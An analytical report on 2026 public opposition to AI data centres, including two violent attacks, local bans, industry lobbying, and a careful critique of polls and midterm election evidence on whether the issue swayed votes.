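In April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Angelo reports that authorities found the man's manifesto, which warned that AI would cause human extinction and threatened murder. In a separate attack, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a "no data centers" sign at the door.

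One of these attacks seems connected with fear of extinction and the other with a local building project. Two cases are far too few to show a trend, and it isn't clear from the manifesto whether its author got the idea from company leaders, campaigners or fiction. Some social media users applauded the attack on Altman's home, but people who comment on such posts aren't a representative sample of the public.

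Peaceful opposition has been far more common and has achieved more. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* cites a count of at least 430 Facebook groups against data centres, with more than 525,000 members in total, though some people surely belong to several. Axios reports that opponents blocked or delayed 48 projects worth over $150 billion in 2025, but the delayed projects may still be built. According to Liberty Nation (2026), a conservative website, the news outlet Heatmap found that nearly 100 projects met local resistance in the first quarter of 2026 and that developers dropped about 20.

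Governments also acted. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*). In June, more than 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved the country's first permanent ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that lawmakers in more than ten states introduced bills to pause construction, and that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a temporary national ban. After Politico's September poll, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing of AI itself (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026). But Congress had passed no law on AI by the end of October.

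The industry responded with money and reassurance. Meta said in February that it would spend $65 million on state politicians who support AI. Reassurance may work when it is specific. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that net support for data centres rose by 31 points when voters were told that modern ones recycle their water. That is much larger than most effects in the randomised experiments, but respondents probably answered straight after reading the claim and didn't hear from an opponent, whereas in a real campaign they would. In the same research, only 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make the pledge law. Many people evidently accept good news about data centres but don't want to rely on a company's promise.

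### The November 2026 midterms

The backlash reached the ballot on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. The clearest results come from local votes on data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 measures in ten states. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned four rezonings for a data centre, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

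Other counts differ slightly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counts 41 measures, of which opponents of data centres lost two. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026), from the campaigning news site More Perfect Union, gives two figures for opponents' wins, 46 of 47 and 44 of 47, with some votes still being counted. These were real votes, so they are better evidence than a poll of what people will do. But the measures appeared mostly where opponents had already organised, so 73% isn't an estimate of national opinion.

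Whether the issue changed votes for Congress is much less clear, and the answer depends heavily on the question.

| Question about the voter's choice or priorities | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% | NBC News exit poll |
| Candidates' positions on data centres had "a lot" or "some" influence | 57% | TrueDot, first half of sample |
| They had any influence, when voters could first say that they had none | 33% | TrueDot, second half of sample |
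| AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% | AP Voter Poll |
| Data centres were the most important issue in the vote | 3% | TrueDot |
| AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% | NBC News, October |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters and would presumably have preferred a low figure, which is a reason for caution about the 3%, although NBC's own poll found the same. The funding matters less for the comparison between 57% and 33%, because TrueDot divided its sample at random and changed only the question. The 24-point gap means that many people will say an issue influences their vote when a pollster brings it up, but not when "no influence" is an easy answer. The same must be true of NBC's 56%, since 90% in that exit poll also called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living.

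CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) shows that people can hold a strong opinion without voting on it. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community chose Democrats. But 62% of Republicans also opposed one, and most Republicans still voted for their party's candidates.

The results of individual races are also weak evidence. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favourable to AI, but it doesn't say how many of those who kept their seats did. If 85% of all House Republicans had such records, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to have them even if AI had no effect on the vote. The party was also unpopular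 for many other reasons.

The same problem affects claims about campaign money. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by pro-AI super PACs lost (a super PAC can spend unlimited sums on a campaign but can't give money to the candidate). Husted and other losing Republicans might also have lost without that money. Democratic-aligned groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, yet *Reason* reports that Democrats who featured the issue tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which made it hard to stand out on the issue. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to use it.

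Polls by campaigners deserve more caution than the exit polls. The environmental group Climate Power announced that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Such an advantage shows which party voters prefer on an issue, not how many chose a candidate because of it. Before the election, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette found that 58% of 1,000 voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, took this as a sign that AI fears might influence the midterms, but the figure measures voters' views on the policy, not how much the issue matters to them.

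Data centres were the deciding issue in nearly all of the local measures and may have tipped some close races, but there is no good evidence that they decided who controls Congress. Superhuman AI probably mattered even less. In September, Wilkins (2026) complained in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* that neither party would campaign on the public's mistrust of AI laboratories. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills and 15% said harm from AI.
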